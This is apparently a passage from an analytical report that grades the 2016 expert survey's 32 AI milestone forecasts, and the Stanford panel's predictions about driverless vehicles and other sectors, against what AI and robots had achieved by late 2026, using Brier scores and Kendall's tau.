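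The LEGO milestone (8.4) requires a robot to assemble any set from the pieces and instructions, using non-specialised hardware, but sets no minimum speed. The nearest evidence, from other kinds of assembly, is discouraging. In February 2026 Rivière and Denain put building IKEA furniture at the "early research stage". In the best demonstration, a robot positioned planks of a single type while a person did all the screwing. Robots that insert keys or laces were typically three to five times slower than people, with low or unclear reliability. A robot that places each LEGO brick correctly 99.5% of the time would finish a 1,000-piece set without a mistake less than 1% of the time, so it would have to be very good at noticing and repairing its errors.

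Robots did much better at running. The milestone was for a two-legged robot to beat the fastest human runners over 5 km through city streets (11.8). In April 2026 a self-steering robot from the phone maker Honor won a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) also reports that the previous year's winner took 2 hours 40 minutes. The human record is 57 minutes 20 seconds, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026). Ars Technica's *Robot runner handily beats humans in half-marathon, setting new record* (2026) reports that robots also outran the fastest people competing that day.

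The robot averaged 11 minutes 57 seconds per 5 km over the half-marathon, while the best men take more than twelve and a half minutes to run 5 km alone. In August robots also beat the men's record for 1,500 metres, according to Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?*, though in robot-only categories and conditions. Since robots have beaten the best men's times at both a shorter and a much longer distance, they would almost certainly win at 5 km. The 5 km race is the only physical milestone that AI has met.

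### Songs and novels

One milestone was to compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40, as a complete audio file (11.4). Music generators now produce whole songs with vocals from a short description. In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer published a survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which 97% of 9,000 people failed to tell AI tracks from human ones. That month "Walk My Walk", a song by an AI act named Breaking Rust, topped Billboard's chart of country downloads.

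About 3,000 sales were enough to top that chart, whereas a hit on the main chart needs radio play and millions of streams. A strict grader should therefore wait until a wholly machine-made song reaches the main chart. But the description only requires a song "good enough to reach" it, and plenty of songs that are good enough never chart because they lack a famous singer or a marketing budget. If listeners can't hear the difference, quality probably isn't what holds AI songs back. The lenient reading seems better, although listeners who can't tell that a song is artificial may still not want to hear it again.

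A related milestone was for AI to produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift (10.8). In April 2023 an anonymous producer released "Heart on My Sleeve", which used AI to imitate the voices of Drake and The Weeknd and fooled many people, but a human had written the song. Music generators have improved since then, so this milestone also counts as reached, but only on a lenient reading.

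AI probably still can't write a novel or short story good enough for the *New York Times* best-seller list (33), but this milestone is undecided. Planned Obsolescence judged in August 2026 that AI clearly couldn't yet write an original text adventure game or visual novel as good as the best human ones, and described AI agents' writing as poor. Neither remark is directly about best-sellers, and the list reflects sales more than the quality of the prose.

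### Mathematics and science

Respondents thought AI would take 33.8 years to match the best human entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard maths contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, where the top human score was 90. Those problems had been public for almost a year, which might have helped the model. But Planned Obsolescence reports that several AI systems earned a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, on new problems. The Olympiad is for school pupils, but its hardest questions are not much easier than the Putnam's.

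The research milestone had the longest forecast on the list, 43.4 years. To reach it, a system must "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in today's top journals, and it must generate those theorems itself.

The most famous result of 2026 fits this description poorly. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Any journal would want to publish it. But Bernhard Riemann supplied the statement in 1859, and Alpöge guided the approach. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the work wasn't fully autonomous. A single proof also doesn't show that Claude can prove such theorems routinely.

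OpenAI's results from the month before are less celebrated but are better evidence. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore made progress on roughly one in eleven, which is routine by a mathematician's standard, and it needed little help. The manuscripts are also some evidence that AI agents can explain their research well enough to write the paper, which readers of Planned Obsolescence had doubted in August.

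The last condition is that the AI generate the theorems it proves. People chose those 4,000 problems, but where the model made only partial progress, it presumably had to decide which weaker statement it could prove, which is a modest form of generating theorems. Choosing questions that other mathematicians will find worth asking is a larger task, so on a strict reading AI has not reached the milestone. On a lenient reading it did so in October 2026, because a laboratory with such a model could very likely have it propose and prove its own theorems within a year.

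The final milestone was to spend time in a virtual world, do experiments there and write down the differential equations that govern it (14.8). Programs have recovered physical laws from recorded motion since at least 2009, and language-model agents can now plan experiments and write the code to analyse them. A strict grader would still want to see one system do the whole task in an unfamiliar world.

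### The 32 verdicts

"Disputed" milestones count only on the lenient reading, and their dates are the earliest that this reading supports. All dates refer to public results.

| Milestone | Median forecast (years from 2016) | Verdict | Date reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translate a newly discovered language from one parallel text, as well as experts | 16.6 | Undecided | – | Gemini 1.5 also had a grammar and word list |
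| Translate most texts as well as an unskilled bilingual | 8 | Met | 2023 | General chatbots |
| Provide phone banking as well as human operators | 8.2 | Disputed | 2024 | Klarna's assistant, in typed chats |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert with internet access | 7.2 | Met | 2023 | Chatbots with web search |
| Do the same for open-ended factual questions | 9.8 | Met | 2023 | Chatbots with web search |
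| Answer questions that have no definite answer well | 10 | Met | By February 2023 | Levermore's verdict |
| Write a high-grade history essay that passes plagiarism detectors | 9.6 | Met | March 2023 | GPT-4's history exam result |
| Write readable Python for simple algorithms | 8.2 | Met | 2021 | Codex |
| Learn to sort much larger lists without being shown how | 6.2 | Disputed | By February 2023 | Language models have read the solution |
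| Translate speech after learning only from subtitled films | 10 | Disputed | 2022 | Whisper, with broader training |
| Transcribe accented, noisy speech as well as a typical person | 7.8 | Met | 2022 | Whisper |
| Read aloud so that an expert can't tell it from a voice actor | 9 | Disputed | 2024 | VALL-E 2, without expert listeners |
| Group images of unseen objects into classes | 7.4 | Met | By February 2023 | Levermore's verdict |
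| Recognise an object in real scenes after one labelled image | 9.4 | Disputed | By 2026 | Able models, but no clean test |
| Turn a short video into a realistic one from a very different angle | 11.6 | Disputed | By February 2023 | Unseen areas need invention |
| Win at Go with no more practice than top players | 17.6 | Undecided | – | AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time from video | 6 | Disputed | 2019 | AlphaStar, without video |
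| Play a random game like a novice within ten minutes | 12.4 | Undecided | – | Good results in slow games only |
| Beat the best humans on new Angry Birds levels | 3 | Undecided | – | Unmet in 2023 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | 8.8 | Met | 2020 | Agent57, on 57 games |
| Beat novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 6.6 | Undecided | – | EfficientZero needed two hours |
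| Explain a machine's moves to a layperson's satisfaction | 10.2 | Disputed | By February 2023 | Fluent explanations, perhaps not the real reasons |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 3.6 | Met | 2019 | Pluribus |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 | Not met | – | Good folds, too slow |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 11.8 | Met | April 2026 | Honor's half-marathon win |
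| Assemble any LEGO set with non-specialised hardware | 8.4 | Not met | – | Robots still struggle with assembly |
| Compose a song good enough for the US Top 40 | 11.4 | Disputed | 2025 | Listeners can't spot AI songs |
| Produce a song that passes as a particular artist's | 10.8 | Disputed | By 2026 | Convincing voices since 2023 |
| Write a *New York Times* best-seller | 33 | Undecided | – | AI fiction still looks weak |
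| Match the best Putnam entrants | 33.8 | Met | November 2025 | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
| Routinely generate and prove theorems for top journals | 43.4 | Disputed | October 2026 | OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, on problems people chose |
| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world | 14.8 | Disputed | By 2026 | The separate abilities exist |

The strict count is less likely to change much than the lenient one. It would fall to 10 or 11 if we required every Atari game ever sold or a timed 5 km race. The lenient count would rise to 30 if all six undecided milestones proved feasible, and four of those six are games that a large laboratory might well master if it had a reason to try.

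## Scoring the survey's dates and its order

The researchers in the 2016 survey were good at predicting how many milestones AI would reach in ten years and much worse at predicting which ones. On one version of the question, their probabilities added up to about 13 of the 32 milestones, and on the strict count AI had reached 12 by mid-2026. But they would have scored slightly better if they had given every milestone the same 40% chance.

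### Two ways of asking

Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them (21%) replied. Grace's team left the survey's topic out of the invitation so that people with strong views on the future of AI would be no more likely than others to reply. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who didn't reply. This difference probably matters little, since seniority didn't predict how soon a respondent expected human-level AI.

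Each person considered four milestones drawn at random. StarCraft got the fewest answers, 24, and the virtual-world physics task got 52.

Respondents also saw one of two versions of the question. Some gave the chance that a milestone would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the probability question). Others gave the number of years until the chance reached 10%, 50% and 90% (the date question). Each version therefore probably got only about a dozen answers for StarCraft.

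The two versions should give matching results, but often they don't. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the median answers to both. For a song good enough for the US Top 40, the median answer to the date question was ten years for a 50% chance, but the median answer to the probability question was only a 27.5% chance in that time. Fifteen milestones had a median of exactly ten years on the date question. On the probability question, the median chance within ten years was below 50% for seven of those, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three.

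Wording mattered far more for the broadest forecasts. Respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, but thought it would take 122 years to reach an even chance that machines could take over every occupation. A machine that can do every task can presumably take over every occupation, so the second date should not be later than the first.

To get one date per milestone, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves from both versions, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For 20 of the 32 milestones, that year fell within ten years of the survey.

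Even the method of averaging can move a date by years. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same 2016 answers using the median of the curves' parameters instead of the average of the curves. The date at which AI had a 50% chance of beating professional testers at all Atari games moved from early 2025 to late 2033.

The expected number of milestones reached by 2026 is the sum of their probabilities. If ten milestones each have a 50% chance, for example, about five should happen. The medians from the probability question sum to 12.9, so the figure of 20 is not a forecast that AI would reach 20 milestones by then.

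### Levermore's score in 2023

Three of the ten-year probabilities show how the Brier score works (lower is better):

- Poker, 70%, reached: (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09
- History essay, 25%, reached: (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625
- Laundry, 55%, not reached: (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025

The average is 0.318, which is worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The essay does most of the damage.

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), Levermore scored all 32 milestones about six and a half years after the survey. He used only the date question because the ten-year probabilities were not yet due. The survey counted a milestone as feasible if a laboratory could build the system within a year, so he looked at what respondents had expected within five and a half years.

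He then rounded each forecast down to the last probability that respondents had attached to a date. For example, they gave Python code a 10% chance by year 3 and a 50% chance by year 10, so he scored it as 10%. This left 24 milestones at 10% (including four that he rounded up), seven at 50%, and poker at 90%. He recognised that the rounding was unfair to the respondents.

Levermore estimated that respondents had expected AI to reach about 9 milestones, and he judged that it had reached 10. The Brier score was 0.19. Two days later he changed two verdicts, counting StarCraft as unreached and the explanation of game moves as reached. The total stayed at 10, but the score rose to 0.21. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. The forecast for the explanation milestone was 10%, so its penalty rose from 0.01 to 0.81.

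Levermore also asked how respondents would have done if all their dates had been 1.5 times as far away, or 1.5 times closer. The original post's summary gives 0.26 for the later dates and 0.27 for the earlier ones, but its body swaps the two scores. The revised version gives 0.26 for later and 0.29 for earlier. Applying his rounding rule to his own table reproduces both main scores, 0.19 and 0.21, but not these. The rule gives 0.24 for later dates and 0.23 for earlier ones on the original verdicts, and 0.24 and 0.25 on the revised ones. All of these are worse than the real forecasts' scores, so his conclusion holds, but they don't reliably show which direction was worse.

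The score of 0.21 is better than 0.25, but practically the same as the 0.215 a forecaster would have scored by giving every milestone a 10-in-32 chance. That forecaster would have needed to know the total in advance. Spreading the respondents' own expected total of 9 evenly, at 28% per milestone, would have scored 0.216 without hindsight.

Levermore's best evidence that respondents knew which milestones would come first comes from reassigning their forecasts at random among the milestones, which worsened the score to 0.31. But he did this only once, and with his rounded probabilities, the average over every possible shuffle is 0.27. The respondents still scored better than that average, so they had some idea of which milestones were easier, but the gap is about half as large as his single shuffle suggests.

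### The score after ten years

Since mid-2026 it has been possible to score the probability question directly, without rounding. This still takes several assumptions:

- The cut-off is mid-2026, so OpenAI's mathematics results from October don't count.
- The strict reading counts only the 12 milestones that AI has clearly reached.
- The lenient reading adds 11 of the 12 disputed ones, for a total of 23. It assumes that AI had reached those dated only "by 2026" before the middle of the year.
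- The six undecided milestones count as not reached.
- Each forecast is the median answer, and every milestone has equal weight.

The date question can also be scored at ten years by drawing straight lines between the stated points and using 90% wherever respondents had already passed that level. By this method, respondents expected about 18 milestones to be reached by then.

| Forecast | Expected number | Brier score, strict (12 reached) | Brier score, lenient (23 reached) |
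|---|---|---|---|
| Probability question | 12.9 | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Date question | 18.4 | 0.325 | 0.246 |
| 40% for every milestone | 12.8 | 0.235 | 0.304 |
| 50% for every milestone | 16 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

On the strict reading, the total from the probability question is almost exactly right, and the totals are also close when the list is split in two. For the 20 milestones with published dates within ten years, the probabilities add up to 10.1, and AI clearly reached 10. For the other 12, they add up to 2.8, and AI clearly reached 2.

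The Brier score is much less impressive, because respondents were confident about the wrong milestones. They gave seven milestones a better than even chance: Angry Birds, poker, StarCraft, speech transcription, a fake Taylor Swift song, LEGO and laundry. Of these, AI has clearly reached only the poker and transcription milestones. Respondents gave the Putnam contest milestone a 5% chance, and AI matched the best entrants more than six months before the deadline.

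Varying the probabilities improves the score only if they vary in the right direction often enough. These forecasts scored better than the same probabilities shuffled at random, which would average 0.278 on the strict reading, but worse than giving every item a 40% chance.

That last comparison depends on Angry Birds, which had a 90% forecast and counts as unreached, though no large laboratory seems to have tried hard. If one could have succeeded and the milestone were counted as reached, the respondents' score would improve to 0.221, while the flat 40% forecast would score 0.241. The safest reading is that the respondents' knowledge of particular milestones made very little difference to their score, however Angry Birds is counted.

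The cautious answers to the probability question score better on the strict reading, and the bolder answers to the date question score better on the lenient one. Anyone who scores only one version of the question on one reading can therefore make these researchers look either fairly sensible or clearly worse than a coin toss.

All 12 clear successes came earlier than their published dates, typically by about two and a half years. The Putnam contest came 24 years early. But these results leave out overdue milestones. Laundry is almost five years late and LEGO about two, and both delays are still growing.

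### Which came first

Kendall's tau measures rank agreement without using the size of any date error. It compares milestones two at a time:

τ = (A − D) / (A + D)

A is the number of pairs that happened in the forecast order, and D is the number that happened in the opposite order. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one scores −1, and random ones average about 0. A milestone that AI hasn't reached counts as later than any it has reached. Pairs of unreached milestones are left out because they can't be compared.

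Of four example milestones, respondents expected AI to fold laundry first (in 5.6 years), then write Python code (8.2), the history essay (9.6) and the Putnam contest (33.8). AI reached the code milestone in 2021, the essay in 2023 and the Putnam standard in 2025, but it still can't fold laundry both well enough and fast enough.

| Pair | Forecast first | Came first | Agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry and code | Laundry | Code | No |
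| Laundry and essay | Laundry | Essay | No |
| Laundry and Putnam | Laundry | Putnam | No |
| Code and essay | Code | Code | Yes |
| Code and Putnam | Code | Code | Yes |
| Essay and Putnam | Essay | Essay | Yes |

Three pairs agree and three disagree, so τ is 0. Respondents ordered the three language and mathematics tasks correctly but misplaced the robot task relative to all three.

For the full list, the forecast order comes from the published medians and the actual order from the calendar year in which AI reached each milestone. The comparison excludes ties and counts "by February 2023" as 2023. On the strict reading, the two orders agree on 184 pairs of milestones and disagree on 105, so τ is 0.27. Leaving out the six undecided milestones gives 0.28. On the lenient reading as of December 2026, the orders agree on 277 pairs and disagree on 139, so τ is 0.33. Respondents ordered about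 two-thirds of the pairs correctly, compared with half expected from guessing.

A few milestones account for most of the mistakes in the order. Respondents expected Angry Birds, laundry, StarCraft, sorting long lists and the 20-minute Atari test within seven years, and AI has clearly reached none of them. On the strict reading, 71 of the 105 wrongly ordered pairs include one of those five or the Putnam contest. Among the 12 milestones that AI has clearly reached, τ is much higher, at 0.53.

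The order of the forecasts can change without changing the expected total. If respondents had swapped two of their ten-year probabilities, giving laundry 5% and the Putnam contest 55%, the expected number of milestones would still be 12.9, but the strict Brier score would improve from 0.246 to 0.214.

### The later surveys

Researchers have asked new groups of experts about many of the same milestones three times since 2016. Zhang and colleagues ran the first of these surveys in late 2019 and analysed 296 responses. They asked when a milestone would be "achieved and made public", rather than when it would be feasible, to make it easier to tell whether it had happened. This wording should make the predicted dates later, because a laboratory has to choose to do the work. Even so, 13 of the 18 milestones common to both surveys had earlier dates than in 2016. The predicted date was 29.3 years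 earlier for the Putnam contest and 24.7 years earlier for the best-selling novel.

That was a large improvement on the Putnam contest, but being closer to an event didn't always help. The 2019 respondents gave the Atari milestone even odds of being reached by 2024, and DeepMind announced its success five or six months after they answered.

Zhang and colleagues also calculated that the 2016 respondents had expected 3.92 milestones to be met by January 2022. They counted only two that had been met, Atari and poker, whereas Levermore counted 10 a year later. ChatGPT explains some of the difference, but Zhang and colleagues were also stricter. They left out several milestones that they thought language models might already meet, because nobody had run the tests.

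*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the next two surveys. The summer 2022 survey had 738 respondents, and the October 2023 survey had 2,778 because it covered six publication venues instead of two. Both repeated all 32 milestones from 2016, including any that AI had already reached. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. From the first to the second, 21 of the 32 forecasts moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year earlier.

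In these newer forecasts, though, 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared had later dates than in 2016, and three had earlier ones. This seems to contradict the 2019 results, in which most dates had moved earlier. The averaging method that Zhang and colleagues used may partly explain the difference, since it could make the 2016 dates years later, as it did for Atari, and so make the 2019 dates look early.

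The wording effect also persisted. In both surveys, people who answered the probability question gave systematically later forecasts than people who answered the date question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues treat this, along with how much respondents disagreed, as evidence that the forecasts aren't accurate. They add that an average of many noisy guesses can still be informative.

Some newer forecasting projects ask about benchmark scores, which are much easier to resolve than "as well as a typical human", but the forecasts still miss. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes forecasts that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, would get close to 90% during 2025. It ended the year nearer 80%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the opposite problem from a survey in spring 2026.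 On a measure of how long a task AI can complete reliably, an Anthropic model was already within the panel's expected range for the end of the year before the survey closed.

### Was 2016 a fluke?

The best-known critique of the 2016 forecasts, Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), opens with praise for them. Alexander found that by mid-2023 respondents had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. Only the Angry Birds milestone had fallen outside their 10–90% range. They had predicted the history essay for 2023, which he thought was exactly right.

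However, Alexander used only the answers to the date question. The group asked the probability question gave the essay a 25% chance by 2026, and the published date, which combines both groups' answers, is early 2026. His most striking example therefore depends on which group he looked at.

The 2022 survey changed his mind. Nine milestones had come earlier than its respondents expected, and none had come later. Respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming so early. Some of the nine had happened before the survey. Pluribus beat professional poker players in 2019, but respondents in 2022 didn't expect AI to do this until 2027.

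Respondents may have assumed that a survey wouldn't ask about something already done, and so read the question as harder than it was. Alexander answers this by looking at five milestones that his judges thought ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey. These had not already been achieved when the survey asked about them, yet respondents still expected them to take between four and ten years.

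He suggests that, instead of predicting dates, respondents may have picked a number of years that sounded reasonable, such as three for an easy task, five to ten for a harder one and fifty for a very hard one. Their accuracy would then depend on when they were asked. If people always say "six years" and the event comes in 2023, those who said it in 2016 are off by one year and those who said it in 2022 are off by five. Between the two surveys, the median milestone's predicted date moved three years later, which is half the six-year shift expected if respondents had simply repeated the same number of years.

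The medians suggest that people like round numbers. On the date question, 15 of the 32 medians were exactly ten years in 2016, and 16 were exactly five years in 2022. But the most common median halved in those six years, so the date it implied moved only from 2026 to 2027, which is evidence against the strongest version of Alexander's theory.

The best test would be to ask the same people twice, but only about 6% of the 2022 survey's respondents had also taken the 2016 one. Zhang and colleagues recontacted people from the 2016 survey in 2019, and 41 gave usable milestone forecasts. Those who answered the date question gave longer waits than they had in 2016. This supports Alexander, though the 2019 wording required a public achievement, which should lengthen the wait somewhat.

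His comparison of early and late events is weaker than it looks. The earliest date in his table for 2022 is 2024, for Angry Birds, so none of the forecasts could have been late when he wrote in June 2023. His count of "nine early and none late" was therefore partly a result of when he checked.

The ChatGPT examples also depend on generous verdicts. Two of the five, sorting and explaining game moves, are still disputed. Two others were met only when chatbots gained web search, but that was just a few months later, so respondents' forecasts were still wrong by years. Poker is his clearest example. It suggests that many respondents didn't follow progress outside their own specialities, which is a serious problem for a survey that assigns milestones at random.

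More of the 2022 forecasts can be checked now, and they look better than they did in 2023. The medians below all come from the date question, as Alexander lists them.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Python code | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| History essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Putnam contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | Disputed, 2026 |
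| Laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet |

The 2022 respondents did worse on poker and the essay but far better on mathematics. Alexander also criticized their ranking, reporting a correlation of only 0.1–0.2 between the tasks they expected soonest and the ones AI had reached by then. Kendall's tau for these medians is 0.42 for the 2022 survey and 0.15 for 2016 under the strict verdicts of December 2026, and 0.41 and 0.19 under the lenient verdicts. The strict 2016 figure is lower than the 0.27 above because it uses only the date question.

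The later group had the advantage of six more years of evidence, and three of the 12 clear successes had already happened. Its medians also contain many ties, which tau ignores. Still, respondents moved the Putnam contest 24 years earlier and laundry more than five years later, which they would have had little reason to do if they were only picking comfortable numbers.

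## Driverless vehicles, household robots and the Stanford panel's forecast

In 2016, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence predicted that driverless transport would soon be commonplace and would give most people their first experience of AI in a physical body. Ten years later, driverless taxis carry passengers in about 14 American cities, but many more people have encountered AI through chatbots at school or work.

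The Stanford panel described daily life in 2030, so its forecasts come true only if people use the technology, whereas the 2016 survey asked what a laboratory could build.

### Eight sectors in order

The computer scientist Peter Stone, who chaired the panel, reviewed its eight sectors nine years later in *Artificial Intelligence* (Stone, 2025). He wrote that the panel had expected fairly near-term effects in transport and entertainment, medium-term effects in health care, education and public safety, and longer-term effects in service robots, low-resource communities and the workplace. The 2016 sector chapters don't state this ranking, so hindsight may have influenced it, although a ranking meant to flatter the panel would probably not have put transport first.

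The table's last column shows how often an ordinary resident of a typical North American city now encounters each sector's technology. "Widely" means in most weeks, and "partly" means only in some places or behind the scenes.

| Sector | Expected | Stone's verdict in 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | Near term | Much of the forecast for 2030 now fits 2040 | Partly: robotaxis in some big cities |
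| Entertainment | Near term | Coming true | Widely: personalised feeds, AI-made songs and pictures |
| Health care | Medium term | Slow in clinics, but more successes | Partly: AI helps to read scans |
| Education | Medium term | Coming true | Widely: chatbots explain homework, and do it |
| Public safety | Medium term | More awareness of bias, growing risks | Partly: cameras and drones |
| Service robots | Longer term | Only vacuum cleaners have succeeded | Little: vacuum cleaners and small trials |
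| Low-resource communities | Longer term | Little progress | Little: few projects of their own |
| Workplace | Longer term | Many jobs changed, few disappeared | Widely: language models in office work |

The forecast puts 21 pairs of sectors in a definite order. The grades agree with 12 of those pairs, contradict four and leave five tied, so Kendall's tau is (12 − 4) / (12 + 4) = 0.5. That is higher than the 0.27 to 0.33 for the survey's milestones, but eight rough grades are weak evidence. The four contradicted pairs are more informative, because they all involve transport or the workplace.

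Workplace uses of AI came earlier in the order than the panel expected because a general language model could help both lawyers and accountants as soon as it was good enough. The panel had assumed that every application would need its own long research project, in which case each profession would have waited for a separate system. It had also expected schools to get tutoring programs for particular subjects, but they got the same chatbots as everyone else.

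Some of the panel's detailed forecasts were better than its ranking. It wrote that the next fifteen years would "probably not bring fully automated radiology", and expected AI to sort scans by urgency or give a second opinion. That was a much better forecast than Hinton's in the same year. The panel did worse in expecting cities to rely heavily on predictive policing by 2030. In 2020, Los Angeles dropped its best-known program and Santa Cruz banned the practice.

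### Promises with dates

The panel's optimism about cars was ordinary for 2016. The panel cited a report headlined "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020", which predicted wide adoption by that year. Stanford Magazine reported a forecast that the number of passenger vehicles on American roads would fall from 247 million in 2020 to 44 million in 2030.

Companies made promises that are easier to check:

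- Tesla's Elon Musk said in 2016 that a car would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.
- Lyft's president wrote in 2016 that autonomous cars would provide most of its rides within five years.
- Ford said in 2016 that it would have fully autonomous cars in commercial ride-hailing in 2021, in high volume.
- General Motors said in 2017 that it would launch robotaxis at scale in dense cities in 2019.
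- Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, said in 2018 that it would order up to 20,000 Jaguars, enough for about a million trips a day, and have them by 2020 or so.

None of this happened on time. The roboticist Rodney Brooks keeps a longer list, dating from 2017, of 20 predictions by industry executives. His *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) counted 18 whose dates had passed and found that none had come true, even late. Brooks is a strict grader and a long-standing critic of the industry, but the list predates the outcomes.

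Brooks sat on the Stanford panel too. Sixteen months after its report, he published his own, much more cautious dates. Most were given as "no earlier than" a certain year, and the table compares some of them with what happened.

| Brooks's prediction of January 2018 | No earlier than | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A restricted driverless taxi service in a major US city | 2021 | Waymo opened one to the public in Phoenix's suburbs in October 2020 |
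| Such services in 10 major cities | 2025 | 2026, if cars used only as taxis count |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Not yet |
| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere in part of a city | 2032 | Arguably 2024, in San Francisco |
| A robot that helps elderly people wash, use the toilet and get out of bed | 2028 | Not yet |
| A robot that takes a package from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | Not yet |

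A "no earlier than" date can be wrong only if the event comes early, so a forecaster who wrote "no earlier than 2090" for every prediction would have a perfect record today. Brooks deserves credit because his dates contradicted what the industry was promising, and because he also gave some deadlines. He said that a city would ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, a prediction he now thinks is in grave danger of being wrong.

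Brooks's date of 2032 is the hardest to defend. He admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years early, but he doesn't count it. One reason is that the cars often choose where to stop, and he rarely gets dropped at his own door. That objection is fair, since he had specified arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points. He also objects that people in a control room can give the cars instructions. That objection is weaker, because he never specified how much remote help was too much, and a passenger who orders a car and finds nobody in it would probably call it driverless.

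In summer 2026, Brooks relaxed that rule for the 50-city forecast in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and declared himself right 18 months early. Relaxing the rule made the forecast easier to refute, but he risked little because so few cities had service. He still refused to count Tesla's taxis because, by his account, people were riding in them or following right behind.

### Robotaxis and trucks in 2026

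Waymo operated in five cities at the end of 2025 and 14 by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), already more than the ten Brooks had expected by December. In October it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Waymo doesn't publish the size of each city's fleet. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg's estimates, including over 1,200 cars in San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix. The city estimates total at least 3,600, a small fraction of the 20,000 that Waymo once planned.

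The best figures on use come from California's regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, about 51,000 a day. Even four million rides a month nationally, the figure Herger's title suggests, would be roughly 130,000 a day, about an eighth of Waymo's old target.

The Stanford panel said in its overview that self-driving vehicles would make traffic jams obsolete, but warned in its transport chapter that empty cars might add to the total miles driven. So far the evidence favours the warning, as Waymo's cars now drive nearly half of their miles without a passenger.

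Waymo has little competition in the United States. General Motors' Cruise closed its service, and Amazon's Zoox still covers only small areas.

Driverless trucks are further behind. In October 2016 a truck from the start-up Otto carried beer for about 120 miles along a Colorado highway while its driver sat in the back of the cab. Regular driverless freight on public roads began only in spring 2025, when Aurora started running a handful of trucks between Dallas and Houston. Within weeks Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. Stone wrote in early 2025 that people already shared some highways with autonomous trucks, but most of those trucks still had a person at the wheel.

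Stone's date of 2040 seems too late for some of the transport forecast and right for the rest. At the current pace, people in most big American cities could well be hailing driverless cars by the early 2030s. But the panel also expected them to own fewer cars, live further from work and stop worrying about parking, and those changes have barely begun.

### Why the service came so long after the demonstration

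In October 2015 Google sent a blind man, Steve Mahan, through the streets of Austin alone in a self-driving car. Waymo opened a taxi service there in March 2025. The 2015 demonstration showed that a car could finish one trip safely, but a company that carries the public needs to know how often its cars will fail.

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the research organisation RAND how much driving it would take to find out. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving a mile without one is R = 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is Rⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as the average (C = 0.95), testers need a death-free run so long that a merely average car would manage it only 5% of the time:

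n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to drive the required distance. Google's cars had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, less than 0.5% of that distance. By the same method, a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' death rate were close to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

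Injuries are much more common than deaths, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough. A company can therefore have good evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries long before it knows whether they cause fewer deaths.

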